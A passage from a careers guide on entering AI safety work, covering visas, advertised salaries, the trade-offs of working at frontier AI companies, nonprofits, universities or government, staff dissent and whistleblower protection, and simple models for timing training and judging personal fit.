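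Visa rules exclude some applicants. Most US employers have to enter an annual draw for 85,000 places to bring in a foreign specialist on an H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers. Universities and some nonprofit research organisations are exempt, which can make them a better choice for foreign researchers. In Britain, an employer needs a licence to sponsor a skilled worker, and a very small nonprofit may not have one. The British Global Talent visa doesn't require a sponsoring employer, but applicants normally have to show that they are leaders in their field or could become one. Government jobs often have citizenship and security clearance rules.

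Work tests and trials can also exclude some applicants. Someone with a full-time job or young children may be unable to do a ten-hour test or a week-long trial, and a person on a work visa may not be allowed to take paid work from a second employer. Employers can help by keeping unpaid tests short, paying for longer ones and offering trials on evenings or weekends.

There is little public data on who gets hired in AI safety. Across all AI jobs in the United States, LinkedIn found that women made up 26% of the people hired in 2025, compared with 50% in other occupations. BOL News' *LinkedIn data shows who’s cashing in on the AI hiring boom* (2026) gives a figure of 18% for the title "member of technical staff", which METR and several AI companies use. These figures don't show how many women applied, so they can't separate biased selection from a lack of applicants. LinkedIn also found that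 91% of AI workers have at least a bachelor's degree. The share is lower among MATS fellows, about a fifth of whom don't have one.

Employers could learn more by publishing how many people from each country and background reach each stage of hiring. If most foreign applicants pass the work test but drop out over visas, for example, paying for an immigration lawyer might do more to relieve a shortage than another round of advertising.

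## Companies, nonprofits, universities and government as employers

A researcher who wants to study how to supervise AI models could work at a frontier AI company, a nonprofit, a university or a government institute. The company might pay more than six times as much as the university. These employers also differ in which models the researcher can use, what the researcher can publish and how easy it is to leave.

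### Advertised pay

The table below compares 2026 salaries for technical safety research. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* and OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* are both for people to run experiments on supervising capable models, while OpenAI's *Researcher, Misalignment Research* is for a senior red-teamer. METR is seeking an evaluator. The AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* is for someone to study models that recognise tests or obscure their reasoning. NIST, the US standards agency, advertised *AI Research Scientist, Applied Systems* (2026) for its unit CAISI. King's College London (2026) sought a postdoctoral researcher to detect deception from a model's internal activity, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Vacancies* page lists two posts on verifying what AI data centres compute.

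| Employer and job | Advertised salary | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, alignment science | $350,000–500,000 | Equity |
| OpenAI, misalignment research | $295,000–445,000 | Equity |
| OpenAI, alignment oversight | $250,000–445,000 | Equity |
| METR, evaluation | $286,000–503,000 | Retirement contributions |
| NIST, AI research scientist at CAISI | $121,785–197,200 | Up to four years |
| AI Security Institute, model transparency | £85,000–95,000 | Pension contribution of 28.97% of base salary |
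| King's College London, postdoctoral researcher | £45,031–63,350 | Contract ends October 2027 |
| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, senior postdoctoral researcher | £50,067–59,396 | Two-year contract |
| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, postdoctoral researcher | £40,178–48,700 | Two-year contract |

Seniority and the cost of living in San Francisco explain only some of the differences in pay. CAISI's pay starts at about a third of Anthropic's minimum, even though CAISI requires a record of peer-reviewed research and Anthropic doesn't insist on formal credentials. By October, OpenAI was offering $380,000 to $500,000 plus equity for another safety research job, according to Segye Ilbo.

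METR says on its *Careers* page that its base salaries are "competitive with top AI labs", and the table supports this. Few other nonprofits can compete with the labs on pay. In 2025, RAND advertised a two-year technical post in Washington for $137,000 to $246,600, and IAPS offered its researchers at most $110,000.

The AI Security Institute's 28.97% pension contribution applies only to base pay, not to the technical allowance that makes up the rest of each salary. At the level the Institute expects for this job, base pay is £44,195, so the contribution is worth about £12,800 a year, about half what it would be if it applied to the full salary.

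Equity is the main financial difference between METR and the companies. Shares usually vest, meaning that employees receive them gradually and lose the rest if they leave early. An offer with $800,000 of shares vesting evenly over four years nominally adds $200,000 a year to the salary, but employees of a private company can sell only when it allows them to, and the shares may lose value before then.

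### Access, freedom and influence

Company researchers can work on unreleased models and see how people use them. OpenAI's oversight team, for example, tests its systems on real model traffic. But company researchers see little of their competitors' models. The AI Security Institute offers staff early access to several companies' models, including records of the models' reasoning, so it can make comparisons that no company could make alone. It also promises ample computing power. University researchers usually have less access and less computing power. The King's project needs to read activity inside a model, which outsiders can normally do only when the model's weights are public.

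People who want to pursue their own ideas may find working at a company frustrating. Anthropic tells applicants that its researchers work as one team on a few large projects rather than on smaller puzzles. OpenAI typically plans oversight projects to last three to six months and expects them to improve future models. The AI Security Institute advertises freedom from product pressure, though it still has to answer the government's questions.

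Junior researchers at universities have less independence than the universities' reputation suggests. A Coefficient Giving grant pays for the King's post and sets both its subject and its general method. At Oxford, the senior researcher pursues an independent agenda, while the junior researcher contributes to the project's agenda. However, university staff can usually publish without their employer's permission. Company researchers publish too. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Science* advertisement describes externally publishable results as half of the team's work, but the company can withhold a paper. CAISI also asks applicants to write research publications, although it has stopped publishing its model test results.

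OpenAI tells applicants for its misalignment job that their findings will directly influence product launches, though executives make the final decision. AI Security Institute staff review companies' safety arguments before release, but can only advise. Oxford's researchers are looking for ways to check compliance with future international agreements. Their work could matter a great deal, but only if governments negotiate such an agreement.

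### Job security and leaving

University contracts are often short. King's planned to interview candidates in late March 2026 for a job ending in October 2027, so the person hired would have had to start looking for another job within about a year. Company jobs usually have no end date, but most American employers can dismiss staff at any time, and a company can dissolve a team whose work it no longer wants. Nonprofits need new grants to keep paying their staff, and government jobs depend on the next budget.

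Unvested shares make it expensive to leave a company, and confidentiality agreements can prevent former staff from using or discussing what they learned. California doesn't enforce most noncompete agreements, which stop people from joining a competitor, but British courts can enforce them. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had held some British staff to noncompete agreements for up to a year.

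Moving from a company into government can also be awkward, because US officials generally can't work on matters that affect a company whose shares they own. A former OpenAI employee who joins CAISI might have to sell their shares or avoid much of its work. NIST requires new CAISI researchers to disclose their financial interests within 30 days.

### The case for working at a frontier AI company

People who think AI could cause a catastrophe disagree about whether to work for the companies building it. Supporters usually begin by citing the access these jobs provide. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* tells staff at these companies that they have rare expertise and influence, which may soon disappear. Critics reply that METR and the AI Security Institute also test unreleased models, without a financial interest in selling them. This reply is good for people who want to evaluate models,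 but weaker for those who want to change how companies train them, which outsiders can't do.

Supporters also argue that safety staff can influence a release when it matters most, and cite OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Critics reply that executives made that decision and had commercial reasons for it.

A third argument is that somebody will have to build the safeguards, and people who worry about catastrophe will build better ones. The main objection is that safeguards also make products easier to sell. OpenAI asks for applicants who "see safety and usefulness as coupled goals". Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings, partly as safety research. The method later helped make ChatGPT popular. Paul Christiano, one of those researchers, has argued that it sped up AI progress only modestly and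 that its benefits were larger.

Holden Karnofsky argues more broadly on Cold Takes that a careful company among the leaders could warn the world about dangerous results, make safety agreements with competitors and lobby for stricter rules. He admits that caution may conflict with staying ahead, and that AI companies can also do harm. He later joined Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, so his view needs independent support. Someone could also accept the argument for one company and reject it for another that had broken its safety commitments.

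### The case against

Critics' most serious objection is that the companies are racing to build something nobody can control. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, along with campaigners at PauseAI, argue that each advance by one company pushes the others to go faster, and that safety staff help their employer keep up. Anthropic replies that if careful companies stopped, the least careful would set the pace.

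Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the AI companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. All of them might be safer if everyone slowed down, but a company that slows down alone falls behind and may not make anyone safer. This explains why a company might continue even if its leaders were worried, but it doesn't show that anyone else should help it.

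Defenders of company jobs add that one safety researcher hardly affects the speed of the race. That is probably true, but one researcher may hardly affect the company's safety either. If the company's enormous importance is a reason to take the job, it also adds weight to any harm the researcher contributes to. Whether the good outweighs the harm probably depends most on the job. An engineer who protects model weights from theft does much less to speed up AI than one who makes a model better at research.

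Respected safety researchers may also make a company look more responsible than it is, which helps it recruit staff and reassure politicians. In 2024 Raymond Arnold, who helps run the online forum LessWrong, urged 80,000 Hours to stop listing OpenAI jobs because he thought the company had proved untrustworthy. 80,000 Hours kept listing safety and security jobs there because it thought people in them could do a lot of good. Staff can reduce the false impression of responsibility, but only if they are willing to criticise their employer in public. Someone who resigns in protest may get more attention because they worked there.

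Equity gives them a reason not to. In the example above, someone who leaves after 18 months keeps $300,000 of shares and gives up $500,000. If the shares double in value, leaving costs them $1 million. This can affect even an honest person's judgement, because they may find the company's arguments more convincing. IBTimes UK noted in May 2026 that an OpenAI researcher who overstated a risk could alarm investors shortly before the company sold shares to the public.

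Employees can promise shares to charity before knowing what the shares will be worth, and Anthropic matches some donations of equity. Donating shares reduces an employee's personal gain, but the employee may still want the price to rise so that the charity gets more. Nonprofit jobs don't completely remove the conflict of interest either, because Coefficient Giving's main donor was an early investor in Anthropic.

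### What happens when staff object

Staff at AI companies have responded to problems at their employers both by objecting from within and by leaving, which the economist Albert Hirschman called voice and exit.

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a policy researcher, refused to sign, though he said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After the report, Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares and wouldn't do so, and it released most former staff from the promise.

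OpenAI also dissolved its Superalignment team that month, after both of its leaders resigned. One, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had become less of a priority than products and that his team had struggled to get computing power. In October 2024 OpenAI disbanded another team, which had advised the company on its readiness for powerful AI. These cases weaken the argument that safety staff can rely on their position inside a company, though both are now two years old.

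In June 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published a letter asking for protection from retaliation. They said broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

Far more people were willing to sign by 2026, when hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees called for limits on military AI in an open letter. They accused the US government of trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. Knowing where staff at the other company stood made it easier for employees at each company to resist.

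The largest letter, "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives also signed it. Zvi Mowshowitz counted 1,224 signatures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Glass.ai had found only 373 safety staff at four leading companies that spring, so most signatories probably worked on something other than safety.

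OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Their support made signing it much safer than signing the 2024 letter, but also makes it a weaker test of whether staff can challenge their employers. The signatories asked the government to prepare for a slowdown, and didn't ask their own companies to start one. It's hard to know what the letter changed, because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in only a week earlier. Axios reports that Altman said the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, and that he himself later spoke of pacing AI development.

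Employees may achieve more with smaller complaints. 80,000 Hours says that OpenAI staff who objected to the company's political activities got meaningful clarifications and commitments. It doesn't say what these were, so outsiders can't judge how much OpenAI conceded.

Other people leave, as Jacob Coxon did when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested, which makes it hard to dismiss his warning as self-interested. But we can't tell from one resignation how many of his colleagues agreed with him, and satisfied employees rarely make the news. Some people who leave go on to do influential work elsewhere. Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project and co-wrote the *AI 2027* forecast, and Jade Leung, who used to lead OpenAI's governance work, became chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute.

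### Protection for whistleblowers

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected employees at frontier AI companies whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it to make a report.

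SB 53 may not protect a product engineer who notices a danger by chance, though California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports illegal conduct. SB 53 also doesn't protect people who go to a journalist, so someone who wants to warn the public should talk to a lawyer first.

European protection is broader in some ways. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower rules have applied to breaches of the AI Act. They cover contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, and sometimes allow people to go public, for example when the authorities fail to act on a report. But the rules may not cover a dangerous decision that breaks no EU law. British law has long protected workers, including those at AI companies, who report dangers to health or safety.

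### One researcher with four offers

Suppose a British researcher with a doctorate in machine learning and five years' experience gets four offers. Anthropic offers $400,000 plus equity, METR offers $330,000, the AI Security Institute offers £90,000 and Oxford offers £55,000 for two years.

If she mainly wants to earn money to give away, Anthropic is the obvious choice. She could donate $150,000 a year, enough to pay about two researchers at Oxford's salary. But this makes sense only if she thinks the job itself does little harm.

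If she thinks dangerous AI could arrive within three years, Oxford looks less attractive, because an international agreement may take longer than that. The decision is then mostly between Anthropic and the two organisations that test companies' models. She could compare Anthropic with METR by giving each a rough score. Say that her work at Anthropic would be worth 10 points if the company acted on it and nothing if it didn't, that helping the company compete would cost *c* points either way, and that METR would be worth 4 points. She should choose Anthropic if

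10 × chance that the company acts on her work − *c* > 4

If she thinks the race does no harm, Anthropic is the better choice when the chance that it will act on her work is above 40%. If she puts the harm at 2 points, the chance must be above 60%. At 6 points, Anthropic is no better than METR even if it is certain to act on her work. The numbers are invented, but they show how two people who agree about Anthropic's safety team could still make opposite choices. She could improve her estimate by asking the team for a recent case in which its research delayed or changed a release.

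If she thinks only an international slowdown would help, the Oxford job may be the best of the four despite the pay, because she could develop the sort of verification tools that the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" want. She might also prefer it if she wants to set her own research agenda, provided she can find another job when the contract ends.

The AI Security Institute would suit her best if she wants to compare several companies' models, advise the government and stay in Britain. The two American offers also depend on visas. METR says it can probably sponsor a visa that avoids the annual H-1B lottery. Anthropic sponsors visas but can't get one for every role or candidate.

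If she chooses Anthropic, she should read the terms for leaving before she signs. She could also write down which decisions would make her resign, show the list to a friend outside the company, and avoid spending money she expects from unvested shares.

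## Career capital, specialisation and personal fit

The researcher with four offers already had a doctorate and five years' experience. People earlier in their careers have to decide how long to prepare, what to prepare for and whether they are likely to be good at it. Much of the advice on these questions is about career capital. 80,000 Hours' *How to get good at something useful* divides this into skills, connections, credentials, character and runway (how long someone could live comfortably without an income).

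### What keeps its value outside AI safety

Many people who prepare for a job in AI safety won't get one, and some who do will later leave. Both groups need to know how much of their career capital other employers would recognise. Nobody seems to have measured this, so the table gives a rough judgement.

| Part | Keeps its value elsewhere | Loses most of its value |
|---|---|---|
| Skills and knowledge | Programming, statistics, security, management, clear writing | Knowledge of AI safety's organisations and internal debates |
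| Connections | Colleagues who move to other industries or into government | People met only at AI safety events |
| Credentials | A degree, a published paper, a job at a well-known company | A fellowship that only AI safety employers have heard of |
| Character | Honesty, reliability, good judgement | – |
| Runway | Savings | – |

Many AI safety employers insist on familiarity with the field, but it is worth little elsewhere. Most people should therefore spend most of their preparation on skills that other employers would also pay for.

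*The career and the community* (2019) argues that people often become influential through their networks and credentials as much as through their skills. One of its examples is Georgetown's CSET, where Jason Matheny's team had excellent contacts and knew how US politics worked. 80,000 Hours worries more about people who chase prestige, and suggests asking whether you would still want a job if you could never tell anyone about it. Which advice is better depends on the job. A senator's office relies more on reputation than an employer hiring an engineer does, because political judgement is harder to test than programming.

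Automation will also change what skills are worth. Qureshi summarises the view of Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, that skills will gain value if AI can't fully take them over, if they make AI more useful, or if they produce something people want much more of. Todd's example is radiologists, who spend about a third of their time analysing images. If AI halved that time, a radiologist could do the same work in five-sixths of the hours, a 20% rise in productivity, and hospitals might well hire more of them. But Todd warns against looking only at trends. He says a student who could become a consultant shouldn't retrain as a plumber, because consultants still earn much more and the gap may take a long time to close.

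### Two years of training or an early start

Suppose that a person who starts work now produces one unit a year. Two years of training would raise their later output by 60%, but they would produce nothing in the meantime. If they have *T* working years left in which their work can still make a difference, their total output is

starting now = *T*

training first = 1.6 × (*T* − 2)

Training increases total output only if *T* is more than about 5.3 years. More generally, training that lasts *d* years and raises yearly output by a fraction *g* increases total output if the time left is more than *d*(1 + *g*)/*g*.

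| Training | Rise in output | Years needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Three-month course | 10% | 2.75 |
| One year | 30% | 4.3 |
| Two years | 60% | 5.3 |
| Five-year doctorate | 100% | 10 |

80,000 Hours gives the one-year example to argue that some training is worthwhile even for someone who expects to have only five years.

Nobody knows how many years are left. Suppose 4 and 20 are equally likely. Training first gives 3.2 units of work if there are 4 years and 28.8 if there are 20, an average of 16. Starting now gives 4 or 20, an average of 12. Training first remains the better choice unless the chance of having only 4 years is above about 92%, because so much more work gets done in the 20-year case.

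The answer can change if early work counts for more, perhaps because few people are doing it yet. If work in the first two years is worth three times as much as later work, the two choices tie at 16. At four times, starting now wins by 18 to 16. If the extra value lasts for four years, early work has to be worth six times as much for the choices to tie, because the trained person is working for half of that period.

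The model leaves out what people learn at work. If those who start now become 20% more productive after two years, training is worthwhile only if at least seven years remain. With that 20% gain and an equal chance that 4 or 20 years remain, early work has to be worth only twice as much as later work for the two choices to be equally good. In favour of training, doctoral students often do useful research before they finish.

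The 60% is also invented, and real gains are hard to measure. 80,000 Hours notes that American graduates earn around 50% more than people who finished only high school, though some of that may be due to what a degree signals to employers. It also cites data showing that American workers' earnings grew by about 6.5% a year between the ages of 18 and 24, but by only 1.9% a year between 35 and 44. This supports investing early but doesn't show that a course is a better investment than a job.

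### How many years to plan for

On the 80,000 Hours podcast in May 2026, Todd described three scenarios for AI progress. In the first, companies automate AI research within a couple of years, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do almost any job done on a computer, follows between 2028 and 2030. Jack Clark of Anthropic puts the chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028 at 60%. In the second, shortages of computing power and other bottlenecks delay automated research until the early 2030s. In the third, current methods stop improving and progress stalls, possibly for decades.

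Todd thinks people who are already established can focus on the first scenario, since they have less to gain from more preparation, while most young people should plan for a slightly later one. A student who has just started university may not graduate before 2029, but someone who has spent ten years rising through government might, at a guess, help 10 or even 100 times as much as a new graduate.

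He reasons that a person's ability to help rises over time, while the value of each contribution falls as more people join. Waiting another year makes sense as long as the first effect outweighs the second. If ability grows by 30% a year and the value of a contribution falls by 20%, a year's delay raises impact slightly (1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04). If ability grows by only 20%, the delay reduces impact (1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96).

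In *Broad timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues against planning around any single date. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and is already doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median estimate for its arrival is 2038, and his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years. He gives it about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, so a project that takes five years to produce results keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He suspects that people in the field underrate doctorates, major career changes and slow promotion through large organisations. But he accepts that direct work is probably more neglected now than it will be later, and that this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. He told Wiblin in August that uncertainty doesn't justify picking whichever timeline suits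 you.

A commenter on Ord's article thinks most people should still focus on short timelines. They estimate a 25% chance of fully automated AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. They also argue that it is easier to plan for a world like today's, and that work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful if AI takes longer, while work aimed at long timelines is less often useful if AI arrives sooner.

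Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) finds that whether people can achieve more if advanced AI comes soon or later depends on the kind of work they do. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately on preventing an AI takeover may achieve most if it comes soon. Donors may achieve more if it comes somewhat later, because new projects take time to absorb money. People who want to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing AI-enabled coups, probably have the most influence if it is more than ten years away. Forethought calls this a rough research note and has limited confidence in its conclusions.

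Others want people to spend less effort on forecasting. In *Enough about AI timelines* (2025), the leader of PauseAI US recommends choosing work that would help on any timeline, such as campaigning for a pause. *Proposal for “Timelines to what”* proposes forecasting when people will make the most important decisions about AI, rather than when AI will reach a certain ability. Some of those decisions could come well after the technology does, which would leave more time to prepare.

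80,000 Hours has become more cautious about long preparation. In *Our new series on building skills* (2024), it said that whether to do a doctorate in machine learning didn't depend much on AI timelines. It now says that someone who expects AI to change everything within five years needs a much stronger reason to delay. The newer advice fits the model better, since even a five-year doctorate that doubled a person's output would break even only ten years after it began. Someone who already has a good offer of safety work should usually take it, because they will learn on the job. For someone without an offer, a year or two of useful training is a reasonable bet on most of these forecasts.

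### Generalists and specialists

Cold Takes lists government, politics and the non-technical jobs at AI companies as suitable for generalists, though it warns that government work probably takes a long time to have an impact. Safety research needs technical ability but not necessarily a background in AI. Security needs expertise or a willingness to start in a junior job, and forecasting needs a strong track record.

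80,000 Hours describes people who succeeded or got stuck with each kind of preparation. Jess Whittlestone studied philosophy at Oxford and explored several careers before joining the Behavioural Insights Team, which works on evidence-based policy. She later became head of the AI policy team at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Another person, Kate, apparently also started without a specialism. She went straight from university to a nonprofit, soon found she could advance no further, and returned to the corporate sector for several years. She thinks she would have done better to go there first.

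Daniel Ziegler could already program when he asked Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, how to get into safety research. He spent six weeks studying deep reinforcement learning with a housemate, reading 20 to 30 papers and practising the main algorithms, and got a job as a research engineer on OpenAI's safety team. Lauren Kuhns spent much longer specialising. She did a doctorate in psychology despite her doubts, disliked it, and found that it didn't help much with the jobs she wanted.

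After eight years as a nurse, Rashida Polk became interested in preventing pandemics and won a Horizon fellowship. In under two years, she was working on congressional hearings about the origins of COVID-19 and about risky virus research.

These cases suggest that breadth matters less than having skills an employer needs and being able to demonstrate them. Kuhns had far more training than Ziegler, but in a subject her preferred employers didn't need. However, 80,000 Hours chose the cases to illustrate its advice, and Ziegler had joined OpenAI by 2019, when far fewer people wanted such jobs. Six weeks of implementing known algorithms would impress employers less now that AI agents can implement them cheaply.

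A specialism can also go out of date. Ord points out that nine years ago there were no large language models. Someone who knows only the quirks of current models is taking a bigger risk than someone who understands experimental design or computer security. Hundreds of people apply for many generalist jobs, so generalists need a concrete achievement, such as running a conference or managing a difficult project, to show that they are more than adaptable.

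### Why the better researcher might do operations

Suppose an organisation has one research job and one operations job, and Ann and Ben would produce the following amounts of value a year in each job.

| | Research | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 8 |
| Ben | 6 | 2 |

Ann is better at both jobs. If she does research and Ben does operations, they produce 12 units. If they swap, they produce 14. Moving from research to operations lowers Ann's output by 2 units but would lower Ben's by 4, so Ann has the comparative advantage in operations even though she is the better researcher.

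The result assumes that somebody has to do operations. If the organisation could manage without it, both should do research and produce 16 units. The result also depends on who else is available. If the organisation could hire Cara, who would produce 7 units in operations, Ann should do research and Cara operations, for a total of 17.

If Ann disliked operations so much that her output there fell below 6 units, the pair would do better with her in research. In a real job market, she wouldn't know Ben's numbers. She could ask several employers which of the two jobs is harder to fill, but a long-standing vacancy may just be badly paid.

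### How much people differ, and how well anyone can predict it

Personal fit matters more in jobs where some people produce much more than others. Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch (1990), in *Individual Differences in Output Variability as a Function of Job Complexity*, found that the standard deviation of output was about 19% of the average in simple jobs and 48% in complex ones. If output follows a bell curve, someone who produces more than 84% of colleagues in a complex job produces about 48% more than average.

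*The Best and the Rest* (O'Boyle and Aguinis, 2012) found much larger gaps. Among more than 600,000 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, a small minority accounted for a large share of the papers, awards and wins. These measures may exaggerate differences in ability, because success often brings more money, attention and opportunities. There don't seem to be comparable figures for AI safety.

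Predicting who will do well in a job is hard. Even good hiring tests pick the better of two applicants only about six times in ten, and people who have never tried a job know less about their own chances than they may think. 80,000 Hours cites a meta-analysis which found that the amount of deliberate practice explained little of the difference in performance between professionals.

People can judge their fit for research better from several early projects than from one. In *Quantifying the Evolution of Individual Scientific Impact* (2016), Sinatra, Wang and colleagues found that a scientist's most influential paper was equally likely to come anywhere in the sequence of their publications. One disappointing project is therefore weak evidence of whether someone should be a researcher. But some scientists consistently got more out of their ideas than others, and that difference is easier to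 see over several projects.

### Cheap trials and when to stop

Suppose someone would produce 6 units a year in operations. They think they have a 20% chance of being an excellent researcher and producing 10 units, and an 80% chance of producing only 3. Their expected output in research is 4.4 units, so without more information they should choose operations.

They could first spend a month on a small research project, which would take the place of about half a unit of other work. Suppose the project goes well for 70% of people who would be excellent researchers and 20% of the others. If they switch to research only when it goes well, they gain an average of 0.8 units over ten years. That is only slightly more than the work they lose, because most people whose projects go well would not be excellent researchers.

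If they instead follow a successful first project with a second, with a different mentor and subject, and switch only if both go well, the average gain rises to about 3 units. The projects use only about 0.65 units on average, because most people stop after the first. Small trials work best in a series, where people use the result of each one to decide whether the next is worthwhile. The first could be as small as a conversation with someone who does the job, or a weekend spent trying to reproduce a published result.

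A rule set in advance makes it easier to stop at the right time. A person might decide to leave research if, after two projects, no experienced researcher would recommend them for a job. Time already spent should not affect the decision, so a doctoral student with one year left should compare only that year with the benefit of finishing, which can be large. 80,000 Hours cites the economist Bryan Caplan's estimate that the last year of an American college degree raises earnings by roughly 30%, compared with about 6% for each earlier year.

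Todd suggests spending about three months learning about the field, talking to people in it and applying for jobs and fellowships. Anyone who gets no offers could then spend a year or two learning a useful skill elsewhere, such as at a start-up or in government. Holden Karnofsky also advises against rushing into a job that is a mediocre fit. He goes further in *Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass*, arguing that people who excel in an unrelated field get to know other very capable people and can persuade them to do good. This may work over a long career, but it is a poor plan for someone who thinks the next five years will be decisive.

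### What the next-best candidate would have done

If an applicant would produce 10 units in a job, and the employer would otherwise have hired someone who produced 9, the applicant adds only 1 unit by taking it. People often use this replaceability argument to conclude that they should avoid popular jobs.

This calculation leaves out what the runner-up does instead. Suppose the runner-up takes another job and produces 8 units there, where the employer would otherwise have hired someone who produced 6. Those 2 extra units bring the first applicant's contribution to 3 units, not 1, and the person displaced from the second job may add something elsewhere too. A full calculation would also subtract whatever the first applicant would have added in their next-best job.

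Some employers would leave the job empty if they didn't find the right person, so the applicant they hire adds the full 10 units. Reports of shortages suggest that this is common for senior jobs and much less common for junior ones. Employers may also create an extra job when they find two strong candidates. Applicants rarely know which of these would happen, or how good the runner-up is. 80,000 Hours said in 2015 that it had overstated the importance of the argument.

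An applicant can still ask an employer what it would do if they turned down the offer. An answer like "we'd readvertise in the spring" is more useful than a guess about the runner-up. But people should be wary of using replaceability to excuse taking a harmful job. Someone unusually good at making dangerous AI more capable would do more harm than their replacement, and the employer may not have a replacement.

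## Entering in mid-career, switching tracks and getting advice

Someone with 15 years in another profession usually has more skills, contacts and savings than a recent graduate, but AI safety employers often reject such applicants before the first interview. Several nonprofits offer career changers free advice, though it's hard to tell how much it helps.

### Why employers reject experienced applicants early

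The usual explanation for why mid-career applicants struggle to get hired is that they lack knowledge of the field, which busy employers are reluctant to teach. Employers want this knowledge most in senior staff, who help decide strategy. 80,000 Hours adds that people tend to be happier and work better when they share their colleagues' aims. Some organisations now run reading groups for new colleagues or send them to conferences.

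Applicants often don't know how to show that they're familiar with the field. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on 25 interviews, 18 with experienced people trying to enter the field and seven with people who lead organisations or work on recruitment. Five of the seven described screening questions that mostly tested familiarity with the community, such as which events an applicant had attended and which terms they knew. Three organisations had trouble judging credentials from outside the field. Nine candidates didn't know which signals mattered to employers.

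Employers can also be wrong about other professions. A reader with over 20 years in public health replied that several people had described former government employees as too rigid for AI safety. Yet public health staff constantly have to make decisions with too little information, and AI safety organisations say they need people who can do that.

Applicants aren't always rejected for knowing too little about AI safety. One organisation found that people with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. Good candidates can also be rejected because there are too many of them, however much they know about AI safety. One job attracted 670 applications, and one hiring manager regularly found at least 20 people per round who seemed qualified to advance.

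Most of the 18 career changers came forward after an earlier article on the same subject, so they may be more frustrated than average. Their complaints about missing feedback are still easy to believe. One candidate for a job managing a small team went through eight stages in eight months, including two work tests totaling eight hours.

### A transition step by step

*From comfort zone to frontiers of impact* (2025) is by Jim, who was a 57-year-old urban planning consultant when he began looking for work on existential risk in 2023. He became operations director at MATS in June 2025. He recorded about 740 hours of effort up to the end of 2024, broken down below using his percentages.

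| Step | Hours | What he did |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | 289 | 3 courses, 100 podcasts, 15 video lectures, 12 papers |
| Coaching and contacts | 215 | 5 coaching services, 4 conferences, 136 one-to-one conversations |
| Applying | 81 | 21 applications |
| Incubator | 74 | A five-week programme for people who might start an organisation |
| Contract work | 81 | 3 short contracts |

Learning took Jim the most time, though it needn't cost much, since many introductory courses are free. He says he already had the operations skills he offered MATS when he began, and that the courses and conversations mainly taught him the field's language, history and organisations.

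His contacts gave him information he couldn't get from a course. By his fourth conference, people were telling him about jobs before employers advertised them. He asked nine people for advice before his MATS interview.

The next step is to produce work that somebody in the field can vouch for. Jim spent six months as the part-time, unpaid chief operating officer of Cadenza Labs, a research group he had met through the incubator, and helped it write funding proposals. The Centre for Effective Altruism, where he had applied for a job, paid him to prepare its first operations budget. These projects also helped him move into a permanent job. Three of the four references he gave MATS came from people he had met during his search, and only one came from his 30-year career.

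The offer came after 50 rejections. Jim later counted 24 applications in 2024 and 27 in the first four months of 2025. The seven work tests he did in 2025 took 27 hours and paid $1,510. If his time was worth $50 an hour, the 740 hours cost him $37,000, before travel. He could do this because he had savings, a reduced workload and a supportive family. One reader suggested that he could do more good by keeping his old job and donating. Jim agreed that this was possible, but he wanted to do the work himself.

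In *Experience of a generalist transitioning into AI safety* (2026), a freelance web designer describes an earlier stage of the move into the field. Over six months the designer had two careers advice calls, took a short course, attended a conference and did two large unpaid projects, including a complete redesign of one organisation's website. Work for commercial clients covered the designer's living costs. By June 2026 the designer had some promising leads but no confirmed paid work. The designer worries that employers could exploit people who care about the cause and believe they have to work for free to get hired.

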